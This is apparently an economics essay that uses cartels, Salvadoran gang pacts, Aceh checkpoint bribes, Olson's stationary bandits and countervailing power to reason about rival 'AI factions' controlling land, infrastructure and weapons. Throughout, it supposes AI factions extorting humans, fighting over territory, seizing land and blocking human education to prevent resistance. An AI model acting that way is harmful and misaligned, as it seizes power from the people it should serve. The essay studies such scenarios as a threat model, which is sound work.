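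Over time, refusing to sell also became less attractive. European diseases killed large numbers of Native people. Settlers on land the government had already bought cleared the forests and drove away the game, which made neighboring land less useful to Native hunters. The government could then return with another low offer. A rival buyer would have helped the sellers, because land that was losing its value for hunting was still valuable to settlers.

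### Prices for Māori land

New Zealand has a record of prices both with and without competition, which Kades's analysis lacks. Under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the British Crown claimed the exclusive right to buy land from the Māori, the country's indigenous people. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner, 2000) reports that by 1844 the colonial government had spent slightly more than £4,000 on land and taken in more than £40,000 from selling it.

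Between 1851 and 1862 the Crown bought about 1.5 million acres in the Hawke's Bay district for a little over 6 pence an acre. The government let private buyers into the market in 1865, and by 1873 they had bought 145,233 acres in the same district at an average of more than 13½ shillings (162 pence) an acre. Banner puts this at 27 times the Crown's price.

Competition probably explains only part of that difference. Banner warns that many things change land prices over time and that the quality of the land varied. Private buyers also bought only about a tenth as much land as the Crown had, and they may have chosen the best land.

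A better comparison comes from the 1870s and early 1880s, when the government and private buyers were both active. The government could bar competitors from a piece of land by announcing plans to negotiate for it. It paid slightly over 3 shillings an acre on average, 53% of what private buyers paid. On that evidence, competition nearly doubled the price. The effect may have been larger at times, since in the 1890s the government sometimes paid only a fifth of what private settlers offered.

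Banner also explains why competition should matter most to sellers who know less than the buyers. Suppose a Māori owner thinks a field is worth £10, and British buyers know that settlers will soon pay £100 for it. A single buyer can get the field by offering £11. If several buyers know the true value, they will outbid each other until the price is close to £100, even if the owner never learns why. Humans would be in a similar position if they sold land to AI factions that were much better at forecasting prices.

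But the years just before 1840 show that having many buyers does not always get sellers a good price. Speculators rushed to buy land before Britain took over, and they paid slightly less than the government did later. Some Māori sellers misunderstood what a sale meant to the British, and many supposed sellers had no authority to sell. Buyers could hardly bid the price up to the land's value when it was unclear who owned the land or what they were buying.

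The higher prices after 1865 did not make the Māori rich, either. During the 1850s many North Island tribes had agreed to stop selling and placed their land under a king who could forbid sales. The 1865 law that readmitted private buyers also broke up this agreement by creating a Native Land Court, which replaced tribal control with titles that individual owners could sell. Selling had required broad agreement within a tribe, but now a single member who needed money could bring the land before the court, and everyone else had to attend or risk losing their share.

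So much land came up for sale that prices fell sharply by the early 1870s. Attending court was also expensive because sittings could last for months and were often far from the owners' homes. One land buyer recalled a three-month sitting at Hokianga where the Māori received £13,000 for their land and spent it all on food and lodging. Although the Māori now had competing buyers, they had lost much of their ability to act together as sellers.

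### Protection from fraud

Defenders of the single-buyer rule said it protected sellers from swindlers, and they had some evidence. New York's constitution of 1777 banned unauthorized private purchases partly because frauds had often angered Native people. In New Zealand, a government commission examined private claims to 9.3 million acres from around 1840 and found that the buyers had validly acquired only 468,000 acres, about 5%. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says the Crown probably adopted the rule because it was standard practice, but also intended it partly to protect Māori.

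Fraud could harm other colonists too. A merchant in Philadelphia who cheated a tribe out of its land was unlikely to suffer for it, but settlers on the frontier might die in the reprisals. This is a good reason to control private purchases, but not to let the government pay less than private buyers would.

Kades points out that the United States could have prevented fraud without becoming the only buyer. It could have required private buyers to negotiate at government posts and prove that each sale was fair, or it could have auctioned the land for the owners and given them the proceeds minus its costs. Banner makes a similar argument about New Zealand, where the Crown could have policed private sales but would have lost the profit from buying land cheaply and reselling it for more. The Crown took more care than the speculators to find the right owners, but it also had a direct interest in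 paying them as little as possible.

### Who decided whether buyers competed

Māori owners who complained about the Crown's monopoly got a brief reprieve. In the early 1840s the government had little money to buy land and would not let anyone else buy it, which frustrated settlers as well. In 1844 Governor Robert FitzRoy allowed private purchases for a fee of 10 shillings an acre, which few buyers would pay, and later that year he cut the fee to a penny an acre. Private sales then rose quickly. But his superiors in London recalled him, and in 1846 a new law made private purchases a crime.

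Even the European empires competing for land in North America had agreed that whichever of them "discovered" a region had the sole right among them to acquire land there. They did not always keep to this agreement, but it worked much like a cartel's division of territory. In a later case, which Engle quotes, Marshall wrote that the principle "shut out the right of competition among those who had agreed to it." AI factions could similarly agree not to recognize one another's purchases outside set borders.

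In 1793, American commissioners claimed that Britain had passed its exclusive right to buy Native land to the United States. Native leaders answered that they had never given the king such a right. They considered themselves free to sell to anyone. But Britain kept to its treaty with the United States and American courts came to reject private deeds, which left the United States government as the only buyer.

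## Humans as bystanders harmed by rivalry

Competition between the fur companies raised Native hunters' earnings, but it also led to fighting, which could hurt people who had no furs to sell. Rival AI factions could harm humans in similar ways. One faction might shut down a power grid that its rival's data centers share with a city, or both might drain a river to cool their machines.

### When the product is harmful

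Economists object to monopolies mainly because monopolies sell too little. If a product harms outsiders, selling less of it is an advantage. In *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972), the economist James Buchanan applied this reasoning to crime. A syndicate that controlled all the illegal gambling in a city would charge more and take fewer bets than competing gangs, so people who want less gambling should prefer the syndicate. Buchanan also argued that past a certain level of police spending, each further dollar prevents less crime, and it then costs less to watch a few large groups than many small ones.

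In the earlier market example, humans as a whole do better under a cartel than under price competition if each unit sold does more than 60 of damage to outsiders. Suppose the two factions sell cyberattacks, which some humans order against others, and each attack does 100 of damage. Stopping the sales would be best, since every attack is worth less than 100 to its buyer. But humans weaker than every faction might be unable to stop the sales, and would then have reason to hope for a cartel.

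Backhaus (1979), in *Defending organized crime?*, objects that a syndicate may also have lower costs. Criminals cannot sue a partner who cheats them, so they need another way to enforce agreements, which a large organization can provide more cheaply than many small ones. Lower costs make more crimes worth committing, so total crime could rise.

The cartel's savings would have to be large, though. In the example, each attack costs 20. Even a cartel with no costs would sell only 50 attacks, fewer than two competing factions would sell under any of the earlier assumptions. The objection is stronger where small operators can barely stay in business. If an attack cost them 60, price competition would limit sales to 40, and a syndicate with a cost below 20 would sell more. Backhaus still thought Buchanan's argument was a useful starting point for new ways to fight crime.

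Another difficulty is that a government that tolerates one syndicate has to keep its rivals out, which lets the police sell favorable enforcement. *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* (Sisk, 1982) examines how Buchanan's idea applies to victimless crimes, where police often act as suppliers to the criminals. *The political economy of organized crime* (Skaperdas, 2001) describes an extreme case of police favoritism in Mexico in the 1990s. In 1996 the government put an army general, Gutiérrez Rebollo, in charge of its fight against drugs, partly because he had led several important drug busts. It then emerged that the Juárez cartel was paying him and that the busts had hit its rival, the Tijuana cartel.

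### Fighting over a prize

Buchanan's argument compares an established monopoly with established competitors. But rivals may fight over who gets the monopoly, and the more it would earn, the more they will spend. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, similarly argued that the usual measure of a legal monopoly's cost to society is too low, because it leaves out the resources firms use up trying to obtain one.

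Economists often describe such fights with a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock. Suppose two factions want a prize worth 100, such as control of a region's power supply. One spends x and the other spends y. Neither gets its spending back, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected profit is

100x/(x + y) − x.

Spending another unit is worthwhile as long as 100y/(x + y)² is greater than 1. Since the factions are in the same position, both stop at 25, where this expression equals 1. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 and expects a profit of 25. If they had split the prize peacefully, each would have had 50. But neither can safely disarm alone, because if one spent only 1, the other would do best to attack by spending 9, and would win nine times out of ten.

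With n factions, each spends 100(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

100(n − 1)/n.

| Factions | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

Adding rivals to the contest lowers the factions' profits, as it lowers firms' profits in Cournot's market. But the factions use up the lost profits in fighting, whereas in Cournot's market some of them go to buyers through lower prices.

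Now suppose each unit of spending does 3 units of harm to outsiders. Two factions then do 150 units of harm and ten do 270, although the prize is worth only 100. Because the harm falls on outsiders, the factions would take it into account only if they also lost something by it, for example if the fighting killed their customers.

Spending also depends on how much a small advantage matters. Suppose spending twice as much as a rival gives a faction odds of four to one instead of two to one. Two factions then spend 50 each and use up the whole prize. If doubling a rival's spending improves the odds only to about 1.4 to one, they spend 12.5 each. Weapons that greatly improve the odds of whoever is slightly ahead would therefore increase spending on rivalry, and probably the danger to bystanders.

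The model predicts how much factions spend but not what the spending does. Two factions that put 25 each into defenses might hardly affect anyone else, while a cheap attack on a hospital's computers could cause harm worth many times its cost. If weapons deter a war and are never used, most of their harm comes from building them.

Skaperdas argues that organized crime resembles this kind of contest more than it resembles a market. A gang mainly sells protection, often from the gang itself. One gang can guard a whole street almost as cheaply as one house, so each area tends to have a single protector. Rival gangs compete through "an arms race with your neighbors," as kings and emperors did, rather than by offering residents lower prices. More competition leaves fewer resources for production, and Skaperdas thinks the result can be less productive than having no gangs at all. If gangs cooperated,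 they would waste less, but he doubts that much of the saving would reach the people who pay them.

### Combining the gains and the harm

The same humans may buy from the factions and live where they fight. In the earlier market example, buyers have a surplus of 800 under a cartel and 1,422 when two factions compete in quantities, a gain of 622. Suppose the factions compete for one period while also fighting over who will have the market to itself in the next. The monopoly is worth 1,600, so by the contest model they spend 800 on the fight. In the next period buyers face a monopolist and have a surplus of 800, the same as under a cartel. Humans therefore gain 622 from the rivalry, but they lose overall if each unit spent on the fight does them more than 622/800, or about 0.78, of harm.

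| Competition before the fight ends | Buyers' gain | How long the winner keeps the monopoly | Spending on the fight | Harm per unit that cancels the gain |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| In quantities | 622 | 1 period | 800 | 0.78 |
| In quantities | 622 | 10 periods | 8,000 | 0.08 |
| In prices | 2,400 | 1 period | 800 | 3.00 |
| In prices | 2,400 | 10 periods | 8,000 | 0.30 |

(In the rows for ten periods, later profits count as much as earlier ones.) Rivals fight harder for a longer monopoly, but buyers gain nothing more from the fight. If a monopoly might last for centuries, factions could spend so much to win it that even slight damage per unit spent would outweigh the benefit of a period of low prices.

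Humans who also sell their labor benefit from the rivalry as workers. In the example labor market without an AI substitute, workers are 156 better off with two competing employers than with one, which raises the total gain to 778. But being the only employer is worth 400 to the winner, so the prize grows to 2,000 and the spending to 1,000. The break-even level of harm is again 0.78.

The total gains and losses for humanity don't show who is harmed. A family with no money to spend and no work to sell gains nothing from the competition, so any harm leaves it worse off. A rich customer far from the fighting may benefit even when humans as a whole lose.

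Humans would do best if the factions agreed not to fight but went on competing for customers. Buyers would then keep their 1,422 and nobody would get hurt. Peace on those terms is far from certain. Once factions no longer have to defend themselves against each other, they may turn more attention to the people under their control, as happened after two gangs in El Salvador made peace.

### The 2016 pact between El Salvador's gangs

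In 2015 El Salvador had 103 murders for every 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, did much of the killing as they fought over territory, which they wanted mainly so they could extort the businesses there. On March 26, 2016, their leaders unexpectedly announced a pact. The gangs would stay out of each other's territory and stop attacking each other's members. A committee of 12 would settle disputes, though one gang representative admitted that "there's always someone that shoots." The national homicide rate fell by nearly half over the next three months and then stayed fairly steady through 2019.

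*Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2025) examines how the pact affected extortion, using the records of a large wholesale distributor that delivers food, household goods and medicines to shops throughout the country. Before entering gang territory, the company's drivers meet a gang representative and phone its security team, which confirms and records the amount. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019. The payments ranged from 50 cents to $140 and averaged about $8. A truck that had to pay typically handed over $16 in a day, about half of what the company paid for a driver's labor.

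The researchers compared municipalities where both gangs had been active with municipalities that one gang already controlled. To classify each municipality, they took each gang's share of the killings that the two had committed there in the three years before the pact, squared both shares and added them. The result is 1 if one gang did all the killing and 0.5 if each did half. The researchers treated the quarter of municipalities with the highest scores as uncontested. Gang killings fell in the contested municipalities but hardly changed in the uncontested ones, where the pact should have had little effect.

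If payments had risen by 5% in uncontested municipalities and by 25% in contested ones, the researchers would have attributed about 20 points of the increase in contested municipalities to the pact. This method removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as inflation. The table gives their main estimates.

| Outcome | Change in contested municipalities relative to uncontested ones |
|---|---|
| Size of extortion payments | Up 20–25% |
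| Number of extortion payments | No clear change |
| Distributor's markup at the shops nearest a payment | Up about 12% |
| Retail price of medicines | Up about 8% |
| Hospital visits for chronic illnesses treated with such medicines | Up about 9% |
| All hospital visits | No clear change |

The distributor charged shops nearly a dollar more for each extra dollar it paid the gangs. It raised its markup most on staple foods, which people keep buying when prices rise, so poor households probably bore a large part of the cost. The rise in hospital visits was especially clear for diabetes, which can cause kidney failure, blindness and heart attacks if untreated.

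Shoppers and patients were bystanders as much as the people caught in the shooting, since few of them dealt with the gangs over these deliveries. The pact made their streets safer and their medicines more expensive. Brown and colleagues calculate that the cost of the extra extortion offset much, and possibly all, of the benefit from fewer homicides. That conclusion depends heavily on the monetary value they assign to a life, and a Salvadoran parent whose son survived because of the pact would hardly accept cheaper medicine in exchange for his life.

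### Why peace raised the payments

The distributor told the researchers that before the pact it had to pay whichever gang controlled the place where it was making a delivery, so it could not choose the gang that asked for less. Rivalry had kept payments down by keeping the gangs busy, rather than by making them bid against each other.

The researchers assume that fighting and collecting money interfere with each other, because a gang has a limited number of members and a war makes every other job more dangerous. In their model, a gang's share of the territory grows with its own violence and shrinks with its rival's. The gang chooses how violent to be and how much to charge for each unit of goods delivered, and the distributor then sets its own price.

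In this example, no shop would pay more than 100 for a unit, and the distributor has no other costs. Without extortion, the distributor charges 50. The model gives the following results at the highest level of demand the researchers simulate.

| | Gangs fight | Gangs make peace |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payment to the gang per unit | 33 | 50 |
| Price the shops pay | 67 | 75 |
| Violence between gangs | 0.25 | 0 |

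A gang at peace charges what it would if it had no rival. The gangs' profits more than double, while the distributor sells a quarter less than it did during the fighting.

Several findings fit this explanation. Arrests for gang-related threats rose after the pact, while arrests for other threats did not. Deliveries seem to have taken longer, perhaps because gang members spent more time on each demand. Payments appear to have risen more at shops that received valuable deliveries, which suggests that the gangs were considering more carefully what each shop could afford. These findings are only indirect evidence of how gang members spent their time, but together they make a good case.

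Peace could also have reduced extortion, since gangs that extort people to pay for a war need less money once it ends. The Colombian drug trafficker Pablo Escobar, for instance, charged cocaine shippers what Skaperdas calls "war taxes". In El Salvador, the time and attention that peace freed evidently mattered more than any savings on fighting.

Rivalry helps payers in a different way when they can choose whom to deal with. Garoupa (1997), in *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement*, describes a model by Herschel Grossman in which a mafia and a government compete through the taxes they charge and the services they provide. Producers earn more than they would under the government alone. They are something like customers, whereas the Salvadoran distributor paid less only because the gangs were fighting each other, and only for as long as that fighting was killing other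 people.

### How well the result holds up

Gangs fight hardest over places with money, where businesses can pay more, so the higher extortion payments in contested municipalities don't by themselves show that competition raises extortion. The researchers therefore looked at changes over time. Payments in contested and uncontested municipalities followed similar trends before the pact, then gradually diverged. The difference was clear after about four months and exceeded 20% after a year.

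Brown and colleagues tried other ways of deciding which places were contested. Moving the cutoff gave increases between 18% and 30%. Using the gang membership and home towns of prisoners instead of killings gave 24% to 28%. Dividing the country into much smaller areas gave 17% to 22%. The increase also held when they accounted for a police campaign that targeted some municipalities, when they used a longer period, and when they used a different statistical method to build the comparison group.

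They also looked for other explanations. Household incomes, household spending and the brightness of lights at night showed no clear change, which is evidence against the idea that peace made the contested areas richer and so better able to pay. The company did not noticeably change its routes or the shops it served. Total hospital visits hardly changed either, though visits for other illnesses should have risen too if safer roads were the main reason people with diabetes went more often.

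The payments come from one company, which had long-standing contracts and usually could not stop delivering. Businesses that could close or move might have paid less, and families the gangs extorted directly might have paid more. Other distributors' medicines rose in price by similar amounts, so the company was probably not unusual among distributors. The increase was concentrated in more developed municipalities, where payments rose by 35%, and the researchers found no clear effect in less developed ones.

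The method also compares contested places only with uncontested ones, so it would not detect a change in what gangs charged everywhere if the pact caused one. The gangs kept exclusive territories, so a truck usually paid one gang at each stop. Rivalry can have a very different effect when several extortionists each demand payment from the same truck.

### From gangs to AI factions

AI factions that divided the world into territories would resemble the Salvadoran gangs more than competing shops. A pact would let each faction spend less effort defending its border and more getting what it wanted from the people inside it. The gangs' pact apparently still held when the study's data ended in 2019, although the gangs were violent, distrusted each other and had no court to enforce it. This supports the earlier argument that a division of territory can last because violations are easy to see.

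The effect might be weaker for AI factions. A gang member guarding a border cannot collect money at the same time, and training a new member takes years. An AI faction could start more copies of its systems to do both jobs, so rivalry would distract it less. Its computing power and energy would still be limited, though, and a serious war might use most of them.

AI factions might also be able to do much more damage than the gangs, which fought mostly person against person with weapons that could not destroy a city's water supply or spread a disease. If factions had weapons that could, each unit they spent on fighting could do far more harm than the 0.78 that canceled the buyers' gain in the example. Peace could then be worth a great deal to humans even if the factions charged them much more afterward.

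But the gangs had a reason to limit what they took. They needed the distributor to stay in business and its trucks to come back, so they generally preferred regular payments to violence or theft that would scare the drivers away. They also lived among the people they extorted and depended on many of them for support. El Salvador still had police, courts and public hospitals, and the distributor reported its payments to the attorney general. An AI faction that needed nothing from humans would have no such reason to hold back, and might take their land if that cost less than buying it.

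People who pay a faction nothing would not face higher payments under peace, and they would benefit from the end of the fighting. But the factions could then turn their attention to whatever else those people had, including the places where they live.

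## When each rival can demand its own payment

Trucks on some roads meet one armed checkpoint after another and have to pay at each, whereas the trucks in El Salvador usually paid one gang at each stop. Another checkpoint doesn't lower a driver's costs, because the driver can't choose between them.

Economists call two things substitutes if people can use one in place of the other, and complements if people need them together. Two bridges over the same river are substitutes, while a bridge and the only road leading to it are complements, so a traveler needs permission from the owners of both. Competition helps buyers when sellers offer substitutes, but splitting complements among more owners can leave buyers worse off than a monopoly would.

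### Tolls on one road

Cournot also studied sellers of complements. His example was copper and zinc, which brass makers need together. Tolls along one road are similar, because a truck must pay them all. Suppose the number of trucks using the road each day is 120 minus the total toll. A single toll-taker who charges P collects P(120 − P), which is greatest when P is 60. Sixty trucks then pay 60 each, for a total of 3,600.

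If two toll-takers control different points on the road and don't coordinate, each sets a separate toll. When the second charges p₂, the first collects p₁(120 − p₁ − p₂) by charging p₁, and does best by charging (120 − p₂)/2. The same rule applies to the second, and both follow it only when each charges 40. The total toll is then 80, only 40 trucks travel, and the two together collect 3,200. Drivers pay more than they would to a monopolist, and the toll-takers together earn less than a monopolist would. This happens because a toll-taker who raises the price also drives trucks away from the other, but doesn't bear that loss.

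With n toll-takers, each charges 120/(n + 1), and the total toll is

120n/(n + 1).

The table compares this with parallel roads, where a driver needs only one. Their owners compete as Cournot's spring owners did, by choosing how many trucks to let through.

| Owners | Toll, parallel roads | Trucks, parallel roads | Total toll, one road | Trucks, one road |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
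| 2 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 109.1 | 109.1 | 10.9 |

With one owner, the drivers' surplus is 1,800. A second owner raises it to 3,200 if the roads are parallel, but lowers it to 800 if both owners control the same road.

Agreement between owners therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. If the two toll-takers on one road agree to charge 30 each, the drivers' surplus returns to 1,800, and each toll-taker earns 1,800 instead of 1,600. But as in a cartel, each can gain by cheating. If one keeps to 30, the other earns most by charging 45, which brings in 2,025 and leaves the first with 1,350. Cheating in an ordinary cartel lowers prices and helps buyers, but here it raises the total toll, so drivers are better off if the agreement lasts.

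### Officials who each want a bribe

*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) applies the same kind of market reasoning to dishonest officials. If a shop needs fire, health and building permits from three officials who each set their own bribe, the officials are like three toll-takers on one road. But if any of three clerks could issue the same permit, the shopkeeper could refuse to pay one and try the next.

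Shleifer and Vishny argue that corruption is very high under weak governments that do not control their agencies. A corrupt government that did control them could stop each agency from reducing the bribes the others can collect. Shleifer and Vishny also argue that bribery does much more economic damage than taxation, because it is illegal and officials have to keep it secret.

### Truck drivers in Aceh

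For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, a study of the Indonesian province of Aceh, Olken and Barron (2009) sent surveyors along on 304 truck trips between November 2005 and July 2006. Drivers usually travel with an assistant, so the surveyors blended in. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. Drivers spent about $40 a trip on bribes, extortion and protection, or 13% of the trip's cost.

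Most checkpoint payments were small, often a packet or two of cigarettes. They worked like tolls, since officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 transactions. Drivers who didn't pay risked a beating, a delay or a ticket that would make them lose days of work.

A peace agreement in August 2005 ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh, and by January 2006 the government had withdrawn 31,690 of its 55,480 police and soldiers there. Many checkpoints closed as they left. On the road between Meulaboh and Medan, trucks passed about 31 checkpoints in Aceh per trip in the first two months of the survey and 2.5 in the last two. The road also runs through North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody and the number of checkpoints hardly changed. Olken and Barron could therefore see how officers in North Sumatra reacted when checkpoints in Aceh closed.

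For every 10% drop in the number of checkpoints on the whole route, officers in North Sumatra charged roughly 6% to 9% more per checkpoint on average. The result held when the researchers accounted for changes over time by comparing the route with the other main road, which lost fewer checkpoints during the survey.

Olken and Barron used the low end of this range to estimate the effect of the whole withdrawal. Drivers stopped at about 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal and about 18 afterward, a fall of 80%. By their estimate, total checkpoint payments fell by only 51%, so each remaining checkpoint collected about 2.4 times as much as before. The figure of 90 is less reliable than the rest because it comes from interviews, and drivers usually couldn't remember how many checkpoints they had passed.

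The study supports the direction of Cournot's result better than its size. The toll formula implies that going from 90 toll-takers to 18 would lower the total toll by only about 4%. It also implies that 18 toll-takers would keep about 95% of trucks off the road, and nothing like that happened in Aceh. Olken and Barron suggest that officers might demand less if high bribes could provoke a crackdown that closed every checkpoint.

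The officers also bargained. Those with a visible gun received about 17% more, and officers charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo. The order of the checkpoints can also affect the payments. Suppose a trip is worth 100 to the driver on arrival, and each of two officers can get half of whatever is still at stake. The second officer takes 50. The first knows the driver will lose that 50 later, which leaves only 50 to bargain over, so he takes 25. On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by about 16% from the start of a trip to the end, as this reasoning predicts, but the other road showed no clear pattern.

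### Bandits who expect to stay

Toll-takers who ignore the losses they cause each other can ruin a road's traffic, and thieves can ruin a village in much the same way. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes places without a government where "roving bandits" take what they can and move on. If one bandit leaves a farmer some grain, the next bandit takes it. Farmers then have little reason to grow more than they can hide, so the bandits also have little to steal.

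If one bandit drives out the others and expects to stay, he does better by taking a regular share and letting people keep the rest, so they go on producing. He also gains by protecting them from other thieves. Olson calls him a "stationary bandit" and thinks most governments of large populations began this way.

Whether the bandit plunders or taxes depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose he could strip a village mill and sell the parts for 100, or leave it running and collect 15 a year in taxes. If he expects to be gone in a year, he strips it. If he is sure of ten more years, he can collect 150 by keeping it running. A settled ruler who fears losing power soon has the same reason to strip the mill as a roving bandit.

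Olson's ruler also pays for some things that benefit everyone. If he takes a third of all income, he gains from building roads until the last dollar he spends adds only three dollars to the country's income. But he raises taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. He resembles the single toll-taker, who charges 60 rather than 80 but would never choose to charge less than 60. Olson compares him to a rancher rather than a wolf because he protects and waters his cattle, though a rancher does this only while the cattle are worth keeping.

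### Armed groups in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses the histories of 239 villages and 411 mining sites in eastern Congo to test when bandits settle down. In 2000, electronics demand linked to the PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, a mineral ore, from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group at the exit can easily tax it.

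When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took control of the mines, taxed their output and provided security. Gold is much easier to hide, so when its price rose later in the decade, groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, and charged miners for permission to work. The groups' behavior depended on what they could tax as well as how much it was worth.

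Settling down was often violent. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. To find out whether people were better off afterward, Sánchez de la Sierra combined records of cattle purchases, weddings and new arrivals into an index of household welfare. He then estimated the effect of the armed groups' presence by using a 2003 peace agreement under which several of them left the villages they held.

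On an index of household welfare, households under a settled militia scored 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores usually vary) higher than households where no group had settled. In a simpler comparison, the gain was 0.24 under militias and 0.32 under units of the Congolese army, which also ran illegal protection rackets. Armed groups that represented foreign interests brought no clear gain, and they carried out 60% of the 931 recorded attacks on villages.

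Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to the groups' goals, on the assumption that militias and the army cared more about the population. But regional militias accounted for most of the militia gain, and households considered them legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 17% for the foreign-linked groups. Either the regional militias cared more than households believed, or something else about them produced the gain. The histories also depend on people's memories of events up to two decades earlier, though the surveyors checked several accounts against each other.

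A follow-up, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, supports Olson's point about time more directly. It reports that armed groups were taxing and protecting many remote villages by 2009. An international military operation then made it permanently impossible for the groups to tax these villages regularly, and they turned to violently robbing the people they had been protecting.

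### Bigger bandits

Skaperdas, in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, objects to Olson that a ruler who stops small bandits may be better at taking things than they were. Suppose farmers who fear bandits produce 60 and hide half of it, so they keep 30. A ruler brings order, and production rises to 100, but his tax collectors find nearly everything and he takes 75. The farmers now keep only 25, less than they did before he brought order.

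*A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001) shows that a predatory state can leave both output and welfare lower than under organized banditry or anarchy. In the model, a ruler's ability to provide protection can make people worse off once he has adjusted their taxes. Olson's argument gives a secure ruler good reason to protect production, but the producers may not keep any of the gain. The Congo results fit this, since the benefits of a settled group depended on which group it was.

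### Which kind of rivals AI factions would be

AI companies today mostly sell substitutes. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can use another, and each new company gives customers one more choice. Factions that controlled physical systems could instead provide services that people need together. If a town got its electricity from one faction and its communications from another, its hospital would need both, so each faction could charge without regard to the other's losses, as the toll-takers do. If each faction ran a complete power grid and communications network of its own, the hospital could choose between them.

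Whether factions are substitutes or complements therefore depends on what a person can do without, not on how many factions there are. Rivalry can lower prices if paying one faction means the person no longer needs the others. But if every faction can still cut off something essential, each new one adds another payment.

Weapons tend to make factions complements. Suppose three factions can each destroy the town's water supply. Paying one not to attack doesn't stop the other two, and a fourth armed faction could demand its own payment. If one faction can reliably defend the town against the rest, residents could choose a protector, and the factions could compete to offer better terms. But no faction can sell real protection if attacks usually get through whatever anyone does.

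According to Skaperdas, a choice between rulers also helps people only if they can move easily and the rulers can commit to the terms they offer. Without that commitment, a ruler could attract people with low taxes and raise the taxes once they had settled. He thinks that rulers, like gangs, have mostly competed by fighting.

These distinctions help explain how agreements between factions could help or harm people. The pact between El Salvador's gangs raised payments where trucks already paid only one gang at each stop. In Aceh, where trucks had to pay at every checkpoint, removing most of the checkpoints lowered the total they paid. If AI factions divided territory so that each person had to pay only one of them, this could similarly help people who had been paying several. It would harm people who had been free to choose the faction that charged the least.

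Dividing territory could also make each faction's hold on its own area more secure, giving it more reason to protect what people produce there. A faction that expected a rival to overrun its territory next month would have reason to strip it first. But Olson's argument assumes that the ruler wants the income people produce. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions this assumption by pointing to Stalin and Mao, who ruled for decades but did not behave like profit-maximizers. An AI faction's goals might have even less to do with collecting taxes.

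Patience could also make a faction more dangerous. *When is a State Predatory?* (1999) argues that development often threatens those in power, so regimes that value the future more may be more predatory. A faction planning for centuries might keep people from getting computers or education that could later help them resist it.

In the toll example, a driver who thinks 80 is too much can leave the truck at home, so no toll-taker gains by asking for more than the trip is worth. People might not have this protection against AI factions, because a town, for example, can't stop needing water. If the town owns 100 and two factions that don't coordinate each demand 60 to leave its water supply alone, it can't pay both.

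## Organized groups of humans bargaining with AI factions

A single household in that town has little bargaining power, because a faction loses almost nothing if one family turns down its terms. It might lose a good deal if every resident refused to work for it or sell it land. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term countervailing power for the bargaining strength that one side of a market builds by organizing against concentration on the other. Labor unions build it against large employers, and chain stores against large manufacturers.

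George Stigler objected in 1954 that two concentrated sides may share the gains and leave everyone else out. In the earlier market example, a cartel of two factions sells 40 units at 60 each. Each unit costs 20 to provide, so the cartel earns 1,600. If an organized group of humans, or bloc, became the only buyer, it might bargain the price down to 40 and resell to other people at 60. The bloc and the cartel would then earn 800 each, and people outside the bloc would still pay 60. The American Antitrust Institute (2020) points to a similar danger when the law lets sellers combine against a strong buyer, because the sellers also gain a reason to underpay their own workers and suppliers.

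### How a large order tempts sellers to cheat

*A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) attributes a large buyer's advantage over a cartel to the sellers' temptation to cheat each other. Size alone doesn't explain why the cartel would concede, because it could refuse a large buyer as easily as a small one.

Suppose the two factions keep their price at 60, each earns 800 a period, and each values next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's. The cartel's future profits are then worth 7,200 to each faction. In an ordinary period, a faction that slightly undercuts the other gains about 800 extra, far less than the 7,200 it would lose in a price war. But if a bloc places a one-time order for 400 units, ten times the usual amount, the faction that undercuts gains about 8,000 extra, which is more than it would lose. To keep each other from cheating, the factions have to lower the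 price of that order to 56, or to 38 if the order is for 800 units.

In Snyder's model the buyer can create a large order by waiting. It has a use for one new unit each period, and a unit that arrives one period late keeps only a fraction θ of its value. With N sellers, who value next period's profit at δ, the cartel can charge the full value of the product only if

δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N − θ).

When waiting destroys all the value, θ is 0, and two sellers need a δ of 0.5, the same as in the earlier cartel. They need a δ of 0.83 when θ is 0.8, and 0.95 when θ is 0.95. Two sellers with a δ of 0.9 could therefore charge the full price to a buyer whose θ is 0.8, but not to the more patient buyer whose θ is 0.95. The buyer doesn't have to wait, because the sellers lower the price in every period to remove the temptation.

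AI factions that could retaliate within seconds would have little to gain from breaking a cartel agreement to win small daily sales. Human buyers can make cheating more worthwhile by pooling their purchases into one large order, because a faction that undercuts its rival wins the whole order before the rival can respond. The buyers must be able to delay the purchase, so this could work for a new computer system that a town can go a year without, but not for drinking water.

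Snyder also finds that when two buyers merge, every buyer pays less, including those outside the merger. The sellers earn less from the merged buyer, so a price war would cost them less, and they have to lower their other prices to prevent cheating. This partly answers Stigler's objection. However, if one buyer grows without merging, the others pay more, because the sellers have more future profit to protect.

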